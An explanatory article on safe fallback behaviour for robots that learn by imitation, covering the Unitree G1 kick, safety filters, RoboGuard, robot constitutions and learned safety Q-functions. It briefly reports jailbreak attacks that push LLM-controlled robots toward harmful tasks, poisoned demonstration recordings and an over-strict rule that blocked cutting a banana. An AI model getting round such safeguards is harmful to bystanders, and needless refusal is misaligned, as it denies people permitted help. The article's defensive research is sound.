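# Safe fallback behaviour for imitating agents: when to stop copying an action that may be harmful

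## How copying an action can cause harm, and what a fallback consists of

Many robots, and some programs, get their behaviour by imitation. A person carries out an action and the machine repeats it, either at once or later, after training on recordings. A safe fallback is what the machine does instead when the copied action is about to cause harm. It might stop, hold still, move away or give control back to a person. Designing a fallback means deciding how the machine detects danger, what it does next and when it may start copying again.

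On 25 December 2025 a blogger posted a video to Bilibili, a Chinese video site, of a robot hurting the man it is copying. The robot is a Unitree G1, a humanoid 1.3 metres tall and weighing 35 kilograms, according to Lam (2025), in *Elon Musk laughs as rival Chinese humanoid robot kicks its teleoperator*. The man wears a motion-capture suit, which records how his limbs move. He shadow-boxes and kicks the air in an office, and the robot repeats his movements "after a second or so of delay", according to Futurism's *Man Operating Robot Accidentally Makes It Kick Him Directly in the Nutsack*. The robot then slips in front of him and, copying his kick, hits him in the groin. It continues to copy his movements as he goes down in pain.

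Accounts of the cause differ. Asia Business Daily's *Kick to Man's Vital Area During Sparring* reported that the blogger blamed the lag between recognising a movement and responding to it, and expected that lag to shrink to about 0.1 seconds. Lam adds that the man and the robot were facing the same way. Notebookcheck noticed that the robot missed a turn but still carried out the next kick. Unitree replied that it had supplied only the hardware and that the buyer had written the combat program. The entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025), classifies the kick as a physical injury and, in AI-generated text, attributes it to a malfunction.

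"Malfunction" may be the wrong word, because the program's job was to reproduce the man's movements and it did so. A robot can cause this sort of harm without any broken part. When a humanoid kicked a small child in the stomach at a public demonstration, its engineers said that it was functioning "as intended", according to Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*. The G1 seems to have had no check that compared the copied kick with where the man was standing, since none of the accounts mentions one. It also treated his posture when he was in pain as another posture to copy, rather than as a danger signal.

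A shorter lag would have helped only in part. If a man walks at one metre per second and the robot copies him one second late, he is a metre from where he kicked when the robot kicks. A lag of 0.1 seconds cuts that distance to ten centimetres. But if he is already within reach of the robot's leg when he kicks, he gets hurt however short the lag is. In a caption quoted by Malay Mail (2025), the blogger called the session an "algorithm development experiment" and warned that robots are dangerous.

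### How a machine copies

The man in the suit is the demonstrator, the person or system whose actions the machine copies. The robot is the imitating agent, or imitator. In the video it mirrors him live, so it has to work out many times a second how to map a human body onto a robot body. Roboticists call this the correspondence problem. *DIRIGENt* (2025) distinguishes between copying the demonstrator's whole movement and copying only the goal. If the goal is a full cup, it may not matter whether the bottle is to the left or the right of the cup.

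Live mirroring usually copies the movement. The step that converts human poses into robot joint positions is called retargeting, and it can include its own safety checks. For instance, *A Closed-Form Geometric Retargeting Solver for Upper Body Humanoid Robot Teleoperation* (2026) pairs a fast conversion method with a filter that keeps a two-armed robot from colliding with itself, which is a different problem from keeping it from colliding with a bystander.

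The alternative to live mirroring is to train on recordings, so that the demonstrator need not be there when the robot acts. Training produces a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the agent observes into its next action. The most common method is behaviour cloning, which *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes as a reduction of imitation to ordinary prediction. The recordings supply pairs of an observation *o* and the action *a* that the demonstrator took, and training adjusts the policy π to maximise the sum of log π(*a* | *o*) over all the pairs. The policy therefore learns to give a high probability to whatever the demonstrator did. The sum has no term for the consequences of an action, so a policy can score perfectly on it without holding any information about which actions injure people.

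Engineers often combine the two routes for humanoids. They retarget a human motion into a reference path for the robot, then train a policy to follow that path. Retargeting errors carry over into the policy unless the training corrects for them, and *OTRetarget* (2026) points out that these errors matter more when the motion involves contact, as in crawling or carrying a box.

The largest policies that learn mainly by imitation are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Developers take a network already trained on images and text from the web and train it further to output robot actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) surveys 89 works in the field. The typical input is one or more camera images, a written instruction and the current state of the robot's joints. One well-known model, π0, was trained on about 10,000 hours of robots operated remotely by people. A more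 recent one, GR00T N1.7, drew on 20,000 hours of first-person video of humans doing the work themselves.

Most VLAs that handle objects output an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions issued at once. The robot executes some or all of the chunk based on a single observation, which is out of date by the end. At 20 actions a second, a chunk of ten lasts half a second, and it does not change if a hand enters the robot's path during that time. Designers accept this because chunking raises success rates. On a benchmark of 90 simulated manipulation tasks, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, measured a success rate of 68.9% for policies that chose one action at a time, 89.2% for policies that used chunks, and 94.0% for policies that deliberately based each action on an older observation. Older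 observations can therefore improve copying, but the robot needs a new one to detect a sudden danger.

### Why small errors grow

No cloned policy is a perfect copy, and one mistake tends to lead to others. Ross and Bagnell (2010) give the classic analysis in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Suppose a policy picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations the demonstrator faced. If mistakes didn't affect later actions, the policy would make *T*ε mistakes on average over a task of *T* steps. But a wrong action can put the agent in a situation the demonstrator never faced. The recordings don't cover that situation, so the next action is more likely to be wrong too. In the worst case, the expected number of mistakes grows to the order of *T*²ε.

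*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) illustrates why errors can grow with the square of the task's length by assuming that the agent never recovers from its first mistake. With an error rate of one in a thousand, an agent would average 0.1 mistakes over 100 steps if mistakes had no after-effects. An agent that never recovers spends about 4.9 of those steps off course on average. If the task is twice as long, that rises to about 18.8 steps, nearly four times as many.

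*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) presents a remedy called *DAgger*. The learner acts, the demonstrator labels each situation the learner reached with the action they would have taken there, and the policy trains again on the enlarged dataset. Errors then grow roughly in proportion to *T*, provided that the demonstrator could recover from a slip within a few steps. More recordings of flawless performance would not have the same effect, because they don't include the situations where the learner goes wrong.

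Researchers have not settled how severe this growth is in practice. Foster and colleagues proved that plain behaviour cloning can also achieve linear growth, under conditions that include a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation and a single policy for all time steps. In their experiment with a simulated walking robot, the shortfall did not grow with the length of the task. Results for continuous motor commands are worse. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) relies on a proof that, in such settings, no change to the learning procedure alone can rule out exponential growth, and Lazzati and colleagues construct a case in which the error can double with every step. These are worst cases that may never arise on ordinary robots. Still, a cloned policy is least reliable in situations far from its recordings,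 and a fallback has to work there too.

### Three sources of harm

Copying error is only one way for an imitator to do damage, and it helps to keep it apart from two others.

Sometimes the demonstrated action was itself harmful. The demonstrator may have been careless, or an attacker may have slipped doctored recordings into the training data. An agent that copies the action accurately then repeats the harm. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes doctored recordings in its tests. Better demonstrations do fix this problem, if someone identifies the bad ones.

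In other cases, the action was harmless when the demonstrator did it but is harmful with a different body, in a different place or at a different moment. Bodies differ in size, and *Robots Need More than VLA and World Models* (2026) also lists differences in sensors, contact surfaces and ways of failing. A motion that looks natural on video can make a real robot touch an object in the wrong spot or press with a different force, according to *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026). *HazardArena* (2026) tests changes of place with pairs of scenes that require the same motor skill but differ in one dangerous detail. For example, the robot puts a power bank on a tray in one scene and on a stovetop in the other. The groin kick also belongs here, because the kick did the man no harm when he performed it himself.

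No improvement to the kick would have prevented the accident. Recordings made on the robot's own body would reduce the mismatch between its body and the demonstrator's, and a demonstrator could also record not kicking when somebody stands too close. But nobody can record every kitchen and every bystander in advance. *Robots Need More than VLA and World Models* proposes that imitators should preserve the physical effect of an action and let the motion vary. By that standard the G1 copied the man badly, because its kick hit something and his had not.

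Lastly, the imitator may copy the action wrongly, through compounding mistakes, a faulty conversion between bodies or poor tracking of the demonstrator. *SafeMimic* (Bahety, Balaji and colleagues, 2025), which teaches a robot household tasks from a single video of a person, reports that directly translating the person's motion fails because the two bodies differ and the tracking is inaccurate. Better demonstrations help up to a point. Cleaner recordings reduce tracking errors, and DAgger-style corrections address compounding mistakes. If Notebookcheck is right about the missed turn, the G1 accident was partly a copying error too, so a single accident can have more than one source.

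### The parts of a fallback

Much of the danger remains even with better demonstrations, so the copied action must be monitored as it happens. A complete fallback has four parts. A monitor scores the current situation, or the proposed action, for danger. An alarm occurs when the score crosses a threshold, and it is a false alarm if nothing harmful was coming. A fallback action then replaces the copied one. A rule for resuming determines when copying may start again.

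For the G1, the monitor could compare the path of the robot's foot with the man's position, and also treat his sudden collapse as a sign of danger. The alarm might go off when the foot is due to pass within 30 centimetres of him. As its fallback, the robot might put the foot down and step back, then resume copying once he is upright and two metres away. Without that last condition, the robot would immediately resume copying whatever he did next, which in the video was to double up in pain.

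Bahety and colleagues' robot has all four parts. Its monitor is a set of learned predictors, one for each type of failure, such as a collision or too much force. The monitor raises an alarm when none of the candidate actions looks safe. The robot then backs up to an earlier state and resumes with a different sequence of actions or a different grip.

The choice of fallback action can matter as much as detecting that an action may be harmful. Liu and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a bottle that it must not put on a rack. The robot can keep holding the bottle or drop it, and the task stays unfinished either way.

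An imitator that stops to ask for help needs a separate threshold for resuming on its own. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe a rule by Hoque and colleagues in which the imitator starts asking its demonstrator for help when its estimated error rises above one threshold, and keeps asking until the estimate falls below a second, lower one. With a single threshold, an imitator whose estimate stayed close to it would keep switching between asking and acting alone. The gap between the two thresholds leads to more questions in total but fewer separate interruptions for the demonstrator.

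### The simplest stopping rule

Where should the alarm threshold lie? The easiest case is one in which stopping does no harm of its own and reliably prevents the harm in question. Let *p* be the probability that carrying on leads to harm, *H* the cost of that harm and *S* the cost of stopping, in lost time for example. Carrying on has an expected cost of *p* × *H*, and stopping costs *S* for certain. The agent should therefore stop when *p* × *H* is greater than *S*, or in other words when

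*p* > *S* / *H*.

Suppose an injury is 200 times as bad as an interruption. The threshold for stopping is then a 1/200, or 0.5%, risk of injury. At a 1% risk, the expected harm from continuing is twice the harm of an interruption, so the robot should stop. At a 0.2% risk, it is 0.4 times the harm of an interruption, so the robot should continue.

Most stops by a robot that follows this rule will be unnecessary. Of the alarms raised right at the threshold, 199 in 200 interrupt an action that would have hurt nobody. To the man in the suit, the monitor would look faulty, but these false alarms follow directly from treating an injury as 200 times as bad as an interrupted session, which is a judgement a person has to make.

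The rule also needs an accurate probability. If the monitor reports 0.4% when the true risk is 4%, the robot carries on, accepting an expected loss of 8 to avoid a loss of 1. The probability must also cover everything that stopping would cancel. A risk of 0.01% per movement adds up to about 1% over 100 movements, which is twice the threshold.

Designers have proposed four ways to make an imitator stop. The first is to check every copied action, before it reaches the motors, against limits that people wrote in advance, such as a minimum distance from any person. The second is learned avoidance, in which the agent learns what is dangerous from data about harms, failures or interventions. The robot of Bahety and colleagues, for example, learns from simulated failures. Third, Cohen and colleagues let the imitator act by itself only to the extent that its plausible models of the demonstrator agree,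 and otherwise leave the choice to the demonstrator. Fourth, Liu and colleagues train the policy itself to stop, using recordings of a forbidden task in which a command to hold still replaces each demonstrated action.

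## First position: check every copied action against hand-written limits

Safety engineers like written limits partly because other people can read them. If a robot has to stay 30 centimetres away from everybody, an inspector can find that number and argue that it should be 50, which nobody can do with the weights of a neural network. Engineers can also prove that a robot will respect the limit if certain assumptions hold, such as accurate sensors and a maximum speed for the people nearby. A written limit also works from the first day, whereas a robot that learns from accidents has to wait for them to happen. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, object that waiting for accident reports would bring little data and cause great human harm.

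Industry already has limits of this kind. For instance, the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 gives guidance on capping the power and force of robots that work alongside people.

### The safety filter

Engineers enforce a limit on an imitator by putting a safety filter between the policy and the motors. The filter passes on any action the limit permits and replaces any other with the nearest permitted action. It needs no information about the task or the policy's training, so the same filter can be used with a live mirroring program or a VLA.

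A bare minimum distance makes a poor limit, because the robot may approach at full speed right up to the line and then be unable to stop. Engineers therefore often use a control barrier condition, which restricts how fast the robot can use up its remaining margin. Call the margin *h*, and let the robot be within its limit as long as *h* is zero or more. The condition is then

*h*(next step) ≥ (1 − γ) × *h*(now),

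where the designer chooses γ between 0 and 1. A small γ makes for a cautious robot.

Let the margin *h* be the distance to a person minus 0.3 metres, and let γ be one half, so the margin can shrink by at most half in each step. When the robot is 0.5 metres away, the margin is 0.2 metres, and it must be at least 0.1 metres after the next step. Suppose the policy copies a movement of 0.25 metres towards the person. This would leave the robot 0.25 metres away, which is 5 centimetres too close, so the filter cuts the movement to 0.1 metres. If the policy keeps pushing forward, the filter allows 0.05 metres on the next step and 0.025 metres on the one after. The robot keeps getting closer to the 0.3-metre limit but never reaches it, because each step removes at most half of the remaining margin.

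That proof assumes the man stands still. If he steps 0.15 metres towards the robot during the same step, the robot has to back away by 0.05 metres to satisfy the condition, and a robot that can't move back that fast has no permitted action left. The proof also assumes that the measured distance is correct. If the camera places the man 0.1 metres farther away than he is, the robot in the example is really 0.4 metres from him, and two permitted steps bring it to 0.25 metres. An engineer who knows the size of the error can add it to the limit.

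### Keeping an escape route open

On a motorway, a driver can make a crash unavoidable several seconds before the cars come close, so a filter has to check that the agent can still avoid harm after each action. Engineers call the situations where this is possible the safe set. Geiger and Straehle (2022), in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, built a filter that keeps an imitation of a human driver inside that set. They count an action as safe if at least one way of driving on afterwards avoids every collision, whatever the other drivers do within assumed limits on their speed and acceleration.

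The policy first proposes an acceleration, which has a forward and a sideways part. The filter divides the possible accelerations into a grid of boxes and tests the one at the centre of each box. It works out the path the car would follow if it took that acceleration and then carried out a fallback manoeuvre, such as an emergency brake or a swerve. It then compares this path with all the places that the other vehicles could reach in the meantime. The result is a number, *w*, and the acceleration is safe if *w* is zero or less. If the best manoeuvre keeps the car at least two metres from everything, *w* is −2.

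The filter has tested only one of the infinitely many accelerations in each box. Geiger and Straehle cover the rest with Lipschitz continuity, which means there is a cap on how fast a quantity can change. Suppose *w* can rise by at most 4 for each unit of acceleration. If *w* is −2 at the centre of a box, it can't exceed zero within half a unit of the centre, so if the whole box lies within that radius, every acceleration in it is safe. The cap has to come from the physics of the car, and the one they derive can grow exponentially with the number of steps the filter looks ahead. When it does, a longer look-ahead needs a finer grid.

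Finally, the filter maps every proposal to a safe action. A proposal in a safe box goes through unchanged. If a proposal's box is unsafe, the filter shifts and rescales that box onto the nearest safe one, and the proposal moves with it. Training requires the probability of each final action, which is easy to calculate when whole boxes move together. Moving each proposal to the nearest permitted point would be simpler, but many different proposals would end up on the same boundary.

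When no box is entirely safe, the car carries out the fallback manoeuvre it stored at the previous step. As long as it has a safe action at the start, it has one at every later step.

Engineers could train the policy without the filter and add it afterwards, which is much less work. The guarantee against collisions holds either way, but the policy may imitate less accurately if the filter is added later. Geiger and Straehle illustrate this with a driver who always keeps the same distance from the car in front. The imitator occasionally drifts too close, and in training it has learned to recover by passing through a risky position. A filter added later blocks that position and sends the car onto the side strip instead. The policy has no data about the side strip, so the car stays there permanently.

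They also bound the difference between the imitator's total cost and the demonstrator's. Let ε measure how far the trained imitator's mix of situations and actions departs from the demonstrator's, let *T* be the number of steps and let *C* be the highest cost of a single step. The difference is at most 2ε*TC* if the filter is present in training, but it can grow with ε*T*² if the filter is added afterwards. Ross and Bagnell found the same quadratic growth in *T* for plain imitation. The analysis assumes that the demonstrator always acts safely and that the filter alters only actions the demonstrator never takes.

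Geiger and Straehle used about 1,500 car trajectories that drones had filmed above a straight stretch of motorway. They replaced one car at a time with an imitator while the others replayed their recorded paths. Imitators without a filter crashed or left the road in 11% to 22% of runs. One of these had been penalised for collisions during training, but it did no better than the plain version. With the filter, the rate was 0.00. However, the filter also made the imitators copy the human driver less faithfully. Over four seconds, their average displacement from the driver's path was 0.57 to 0.60 with the filter, against 0.44 to 0.53 without it.

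Adding the filter only after training also gave a crash rate of 0.00, and the displacement was 0.59 to 0.60, barely worse than with the filter in training. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to add a filter to an existing policy, though the quadratic loss may appear only on longer drives, since four seconds leave little time for errors to build up. The zero crash rate is also limited by the test setup, because the researchers left out starting positions that were already unsafe, ignored vehicles once they were behind the car, and used other cars that could not react to the imitator.

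Scaling this up to a humanoid would be hard, because a grid with ten divisions per dimension has 100 boxes for a car with two accelerations but 10²⁰ for a robot with 20 joints. Geiger and Straehle acknowledge that their grid is practical only in low dimensions, and that planning for the worst case can make a car drive more cautiously than a good human driver would.

### Filtering the demonstrator as well

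A filter can also act on the person giving the demonstration. Broad, Murphey and Argall (2019), in *Operation and Imitation under Safety-Aware Shared Control*, had 20 people steer a simulated lunar lander, which tips over easily, in settings that included moving obstacles and a narrow passage. A second controller calculated how to keep the lander upright and clear of obstacles. This controller had no information about where the person wanted to go, and on its own it would have hovered.

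Near an obstacle, the controller's command replaced the person's. Elsewhere, the filter passed the person's command if it pointed in broadly the same direction as the controller's, meaning the inner product of the two was zero or more. Otherwise, the filter sent no command. Without a command, a lander drifts or falls, which is tolerable only when no obstacle is near.

With this help, the participants succeeded at new manoeuvres significantly more often. The researchers then trained a policy by behaviour cloning on the successful flights and ran it under the same filter, with the policy's command in place of the person's. This partly solves the problem of the side strip, because the filter was already active in the recordings and the copy is therefore more likely to stay in situations they cover. People can also demonstrate tasks that they could not perform safely alone. But the recordings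 show what the person and the filter achieved together, so a policy trained on them may do badly if it later runs without the filter.

### Rules about meaning

Someone has to write a rule about stoves and batteries, or about fire, to forbid an agent from putting the power bank in *HazardArena* on the stovetop. A minimum distance from people does not prevent that action.

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) turns rules like these into checks on a plan. Its system, RoboGuard, is for robots that use a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, to write their plans as lists of commands. The researchers gave it three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone and avoid potentially hazardous areas. As the robot moves around, it builds a map of places, objects and people. A separate language model reads the rules and the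 map and works out what the rules forbid there. This model never receives the user's instructions, so a user can't use them to make it ignore a rule.

The model writes its answer in linear temporal logic, a notation for what must always, never or eventually happen. If the map shows a person in region 2, the rule against harming people might become "never go to region 2". An ordinary algorithm then checks the plan against the formula one command at a time. A plan that visits only region 1 passes, but if it continues to region 2, it fails and RoboGuard replaces it with a plan that satisfies the formula.

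Ravichandran and colleagues prove that no plan that breaks the formula passes the check. Because a language model wrote the formula, they can't prove that it captures what "harm" means in a given room.

They tested RoboGuard mainly against users who try to trick the robot. They used ten wordings of each of seven harmful tasks, such as blocking an emergency exit or pushing a shelf onto a bystander, and ran each prompt in three kinds of simulated environment, for 210 trials per method of attack. Without RoboGuard, the robot almost always refused direct requests for harmful tasks. An automated method for finding prompts that get round such refusals succeeded in 92.3% of trials without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. Attackers who could inspect RoboGuard's internal state succeeded in 5.2%. The robot still completed all ten harmless tasks with RoboGuard running. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard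 cut the success rate of the automated attacks from 100% to zero.

The failures occurred when the language model wrote the wrong formula, for example when it had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. Without step-by-step reasoning, the success rate of attacks in one environment rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. These results come from GPT-4o, which newer models have overtaken, so a current model would probably write better formulas.

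RoboGuard can check a plan because the plan consists of named commands. The robot that copied a man's kick was following joint positions, which don't identify the movement as kicking a bystander. Rules about meaning are therefore easier to apply to a two-level machine, in which a reasoning model selects the tasks and a VLA carries them out. Google's robotics models have this structure (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*).

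### Constitutions for robots

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind wrote rule lists for robots, some with hundreds of entries, which they call constitutions in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. An engineer puts a constitution at the start of a model's prompt and asks whether an instruction violates it. The model answers yes or no, and can add its reason, the relevant rule and a safer instruction.

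AI models generated most of these rules from imagined accidents. One model took an ordinary photograph of a home or office and proposed a dangerous addition, such as a chainsaw on the table, which an image generator drew in. The first model then wrote instructions that would be harmful in the new scene, along with rules to prevent them. One such rule forbids pointing a running chainsaw at any living being. Software merged the rules and removed duplicates. In an optional step, a model invented a case in which a rule gave the wrong result, amended the rule and repeated the process. Sermanet and colleagues want people to review the rules before any robot uses them.

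The researchers tested the constitutions on ASIMOV, a benchmark they built from such images, hospital injury reports and moral dilemmas, some from science fiction. People judged whether an instruction was undesirable, and the score is the percentage of cases in which the model agreed with them. The researchers also ran an adversary mode, in which the prompt told the model to swap good and bad but still obey its constitution. This shows how much of the score comes from the written rules rather than the model's own judgement.

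| Constitution given to Gemini 1.5 Pro | Normal mode | Adversary mode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Three Laws after ten rounds of amendment | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| Two lines on being a good person, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The published headline figure of 84.3% is the average for the 128 rules across the two modes. In normal mode, those rules improved on having no constitution by only 4.1 percentage points, and the comparison is slightly unfair because the model without a constitution had to answer a vaguer question. Two lines about being a good person did slightly better than the 128 rules in that mode. The long list helped most when the model's own judgement was corrupt. But at about 298,000 characters, it is slow to process and hard to inspect, and ease of inspection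 was supposed to be a main advantage of written rules. A list of 32 rules with 12,545 characters came close, averaging 82.3%.

Rules written in ordinary language can also be too strict. In a live demonstration, the system correctly objected to using a knife on a hand, but it also refused to let someone cut a banana, on the grounds that the banana was fragile.

A later version of the benchmark, by Jindal and colleagues, tests whether models respect the physical limits of a particular robot. A typical rule is that the robot can't lift anything over 20 kilograms, and the model has to point to the objects in a picture that the robot may lift. The leading models of September 2025 broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases. They were better at written descriptions of accidents, where the three best named the likely injury 92.3% of the time on average, but worse on videos. When asked for the last moment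 a robot could have prevented an injury, Gemini 2.5 Pro was within half a second of the human answer in 56% of videos.

Newer models follow such rules much better. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026) reports that DeepMind's Gemini Robotics ER 2, released in July 2026, scored 97.9% for following safety instructions and 93.0% for detecting people within a metre. The previous model, ER 1.6, scored 47.2% and 51.1%. Three months earlier, Graesser and Xu (2026), in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, had presented that model as DeepMind's safest for robots. According to Hansen and Xu, ER 2 halts a humanoid when a person comes near and resumes once the area is clear. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) describes a further test, ASIMOV-Agentic, which covers whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe commands, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when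 it is uncertain.

A 7% error rate in detecting people is still far too high if nothing else protects them. In its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work.

### Harms outside the formula

Critics object that a filter can act only on the quantities in its formula. The barrier condition above contains only a distance, so it would let a robot carry a pan of boiling oil past a child at 35 centimetres, even though its proof is correct.

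*SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) shows both the value of written limits and this weakness. It checks recordings of simulated robots against eight families of constraints, covering the surroundings, the objects the robot handles and the robot itself. Some policies completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks but broke a constraint in 18% to 28% of episodes, according to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026). Measuring only task success would have missed those violations. But a robot can satisfy all eight families and still scald someone, because the simulated scenes contain no people and the benchmark would need additional signals to check for closeness to people, heat damage or real spills.

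Defenders reply that engineers can stack several kinds of limit. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. Two filters that each miss one danger in 20 will together miss one in 400 if their misses are independent, but often they aren't. A distance filter and a rule about hot liquids may rely on the same camera, and then both fail if it misses the child. Ravichandran and colleagues likewise warn that RoboGuard needs an accurate map. A stack of filters is much stronger if one of them has its own sensor, such as a force limit in the robot's joints.

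People can also revise the rules. Five rounds of automatic amendment raised the average score of one of DeepMind's constitutions from 68.7% to 80.6%. But ten rounds made Asimov's Three Laws worse in both modes, as the table shows, so each revision needs to be tested again. Sermanet and colleagues accept that no constitution can be perfect and do not propose a universal one. For example, a factory may want its robots to freeze whenever people are around, but that rule would be useless in a hospital, where robots have to work next to patients.

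## Second position: learn which actions to avoid

Homes and streets contain too many dangers to list. Someone writing safety rules for a home may remember the stove and the knives but forget the toddler behind the fridge door. Supporters of learned avoidance therefore want the agent to learn what to avoid from data about collisions, failures and human caution. Engineers can produce much of this data in simulation, and some already exists. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, point out that recordings of illegal driving, such as cars running red lights, often accumulate naturally. It would be much harder to write a formula for the harm a surgical robot might be doing at each moment of an operation.

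Contact is also hard to capture in a formula. Bahety and colleagues note that path-planning software can keep a robot's arm from hitting a shelf but can't predict when the gripper will slip off a fridge door. They add that most safety filters need exact constraints, which nobody is likely to have for a home the robot has never entered.

### Predicting the harm of an action

Learned avoidance often relies on a safety Q-function, a learned estimate of the future harm from taking a particular action now. Bahety and colleagues use one to check each movement their robot copies from a video. Its value is 1 if the robot is already in a failed state, and otherwise it is the probability that the proposed action leads to a failure.

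A separate network predicts the chance of each of six failures: hitting something with the arm, hitting something with the base, reaching the limit of a joint, using too much force, losing hold of a door or drawer, and dropping an object. The overall score is the highest of the six predictions. If the networks predict a 10% chance of a collision and a 75% chance of reaching a joint limit, the score is 0.75, which is above the threshold of 0.7, so the robot rejects the action. But the highest prediction can understate the total risk. With two independent risks of 60%, the chance of at least one failure is 84%, yet the action would still pass because its score would be 0.6.

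The robot tries the lowest-scoring action first, so its threshold of 0.7 matters only when all the remaining candidates are risky. This makes the robot more careful in practice than the threshold suggests. Taken alone, 0.7 looks dangerously high, because under the rule *p* > *S*/*H* it would make sense only if a failure were about 1.4 times as bad as a rejected action.

The networks learned from 43,200 simulated examples of an action and its result. The simulator generated them from random movements and noisy versions of planned movements, so nobody had to solve the household tasks in simulation first. The networks received 3D points from a depth camera as input, which differ less between simulation and reality than colour images do.

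To learn a task, the robot watches a person do it once. Software tracks the person's body and hands, and a model that handles both images and text splits the video into segments that each produce one result, such as an open drawer. For each segment, the robot generates movements similar to the person's and carries out the one with the lowest predicted risk. If every candidate is too risky, it reverses its last movement and tries something else. After about 50 unsuccessful actions, it returns to the point where it grasped the object and tries another of its three grips.

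Bahety and colleagues tested the system on seven tasks, with five attempts at each. The robot had to put objects in a box, in a drawer, in a fridge, in an oven and on a shelf; place a pot in a sink and turn on the tap; and wipe a whiteboard. A person watched and flagged unsafe actions.

| Method | Share of actions that were unsafe |
|---|---|
| Copy the person's motion directly | 13.4% |
| Copy directly, but check with safety Q-functions | 0.5% |
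| Try variations on the motion, without checks | 14.2% |
| Full system: variations, checks and backtracking | 0.6% |
| Behaviour cloning on all safe simulated actions | 10.8% |
| Behaviour cloning on successful simulated runs | 9.5% |

The safety Q-functions cut the rate of unsafe actions by more than 95%. The two cloned policies learned from the same simulations and did far worse, even though they didn't have to navigate or pick anything up. The data was evidently good enough for learning to recognise bad actions, but not for learning to perform good ones.

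Direct copying never completed a task, and adding the checks left its success rate about the same. The full system completed each task in at least 40% of attempts. On six of the seven tasks, it had to use a different grip from the person's, which it found by backtracking. This was slow, taking around 15 minutes for each segment that involved handling something. The checks also raised false alarms, and in some segments direct copying got further without them.

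An unsafe action rate of 0.6% is still high for a home. If each action carries that risk independently, the chance of at least one unsafe action in 100 is about 45%. The system also still relies on a list, the six failures that people chose in advance. Listing six bad outcomes is easier than listing every situation that could lead to them, but the robot doesn't predict any outcome left off the list, such as a burn.

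### Steering back to safety

Reversing the last movement can close a drawer again, but it can't undo a fall. Bahety and colleagues accept that their robot can't recover from dropping an object. *TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) instead corrects a bad action before the robot carries it out.

The monitor combines three scores. Visibility is high when the target object is near the centre of the camera's view, and recognisability is high when the image resembles those from the demonstrations. Graspability measures how close the proposed action would bring the gripper to a good grip. A small network adjusts the weight of each score during the task, because the gripper hides the object from the camera as it closes. With equal weights, the monitor classified none of 152 safe test runs as safe.

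The weighted sum minus a learned threshold gives a margin, *h*, which is positive when the robot is on course. But the margin can be positive now even though the robot is heading for a failure. Ahmed and Begum therefore define their safety Q-function as the worst margin from now until the end of the task:

*Q*(now) = the smaller of *h*(now) and γ × *Q*(next step),

where γ is 0.99, so later steps count slightly less. Suppose the margins over the next four steps are 0.4, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3. Their sum is positive, but *Q* is about −0.1, because one bad moment is enough to break a glass. The safe set consists of all the combinations of situation and action for which *Q* is zero or more.

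The network needs examples of failure to learn where this set ends, but collecting them on a real robot is dangerous. Ahmed and Begum photographed the workspace and turned the pictures into a realistic 3D copy, which took about 20 minutes. They ran the policy in this copy around 500 times per task, moving the objects by up to 5 centimetres, rotating them by up to 30 degrees and disturbing the policy's actions. About 40% of the runs failed.

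When *Q* is negative, the robot looks for a better action nearby. It calculates the gradient of *Q*, which gives the direction that raises *Q* fastest, moves the action 0.05 units in that direction, and scores the new action. It repeats this until *Q* is positive or it has made ten corrections. If *Q* starts at −0.09 and rises by 0.8 per unit, each correction adds 0.04 and the third makes *Q* positive.

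This works only if *Q* has a slope to climb. In an early version the average slope was 0.036, so the same recovery would have taken 50 corrections. Ahmed and Begum capped how fast *Q* can change and trained it to form a hill that peaks at the demonstrated action. Together these changes raised the recovery rate from 20% to 100% in a test with 200 unsafe starting points. A competing method detected danger almost as well, but its score was nearly flat in 97.4% of unsafe cases, and it found a safe action only 6.9% of the time. An agent whose detector only raises an alarm still needs another way to choose a fallback action.

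They tested the full system on a Franka, a common research arm, with two tasks, picking up a particular sweet and putting it in a bowl. In 50 runs per condition, the unprotected policy succeeded 25% of the time on the first task and 20% on the second. The 25% can't be exact, because a quarter of 50 is 12.5. With the monitor and recovery, the policy succeeded every time. Fifty successes in a row are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%, and both tasks used rigid objects on a table.

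The same monitor can check a live demonstrator's actions. When a person steering the arm by remote control pushed it out of the safe set, the system locked the controls and moved the arm back. The G1 had no such protection against the movements of the man in the suit.

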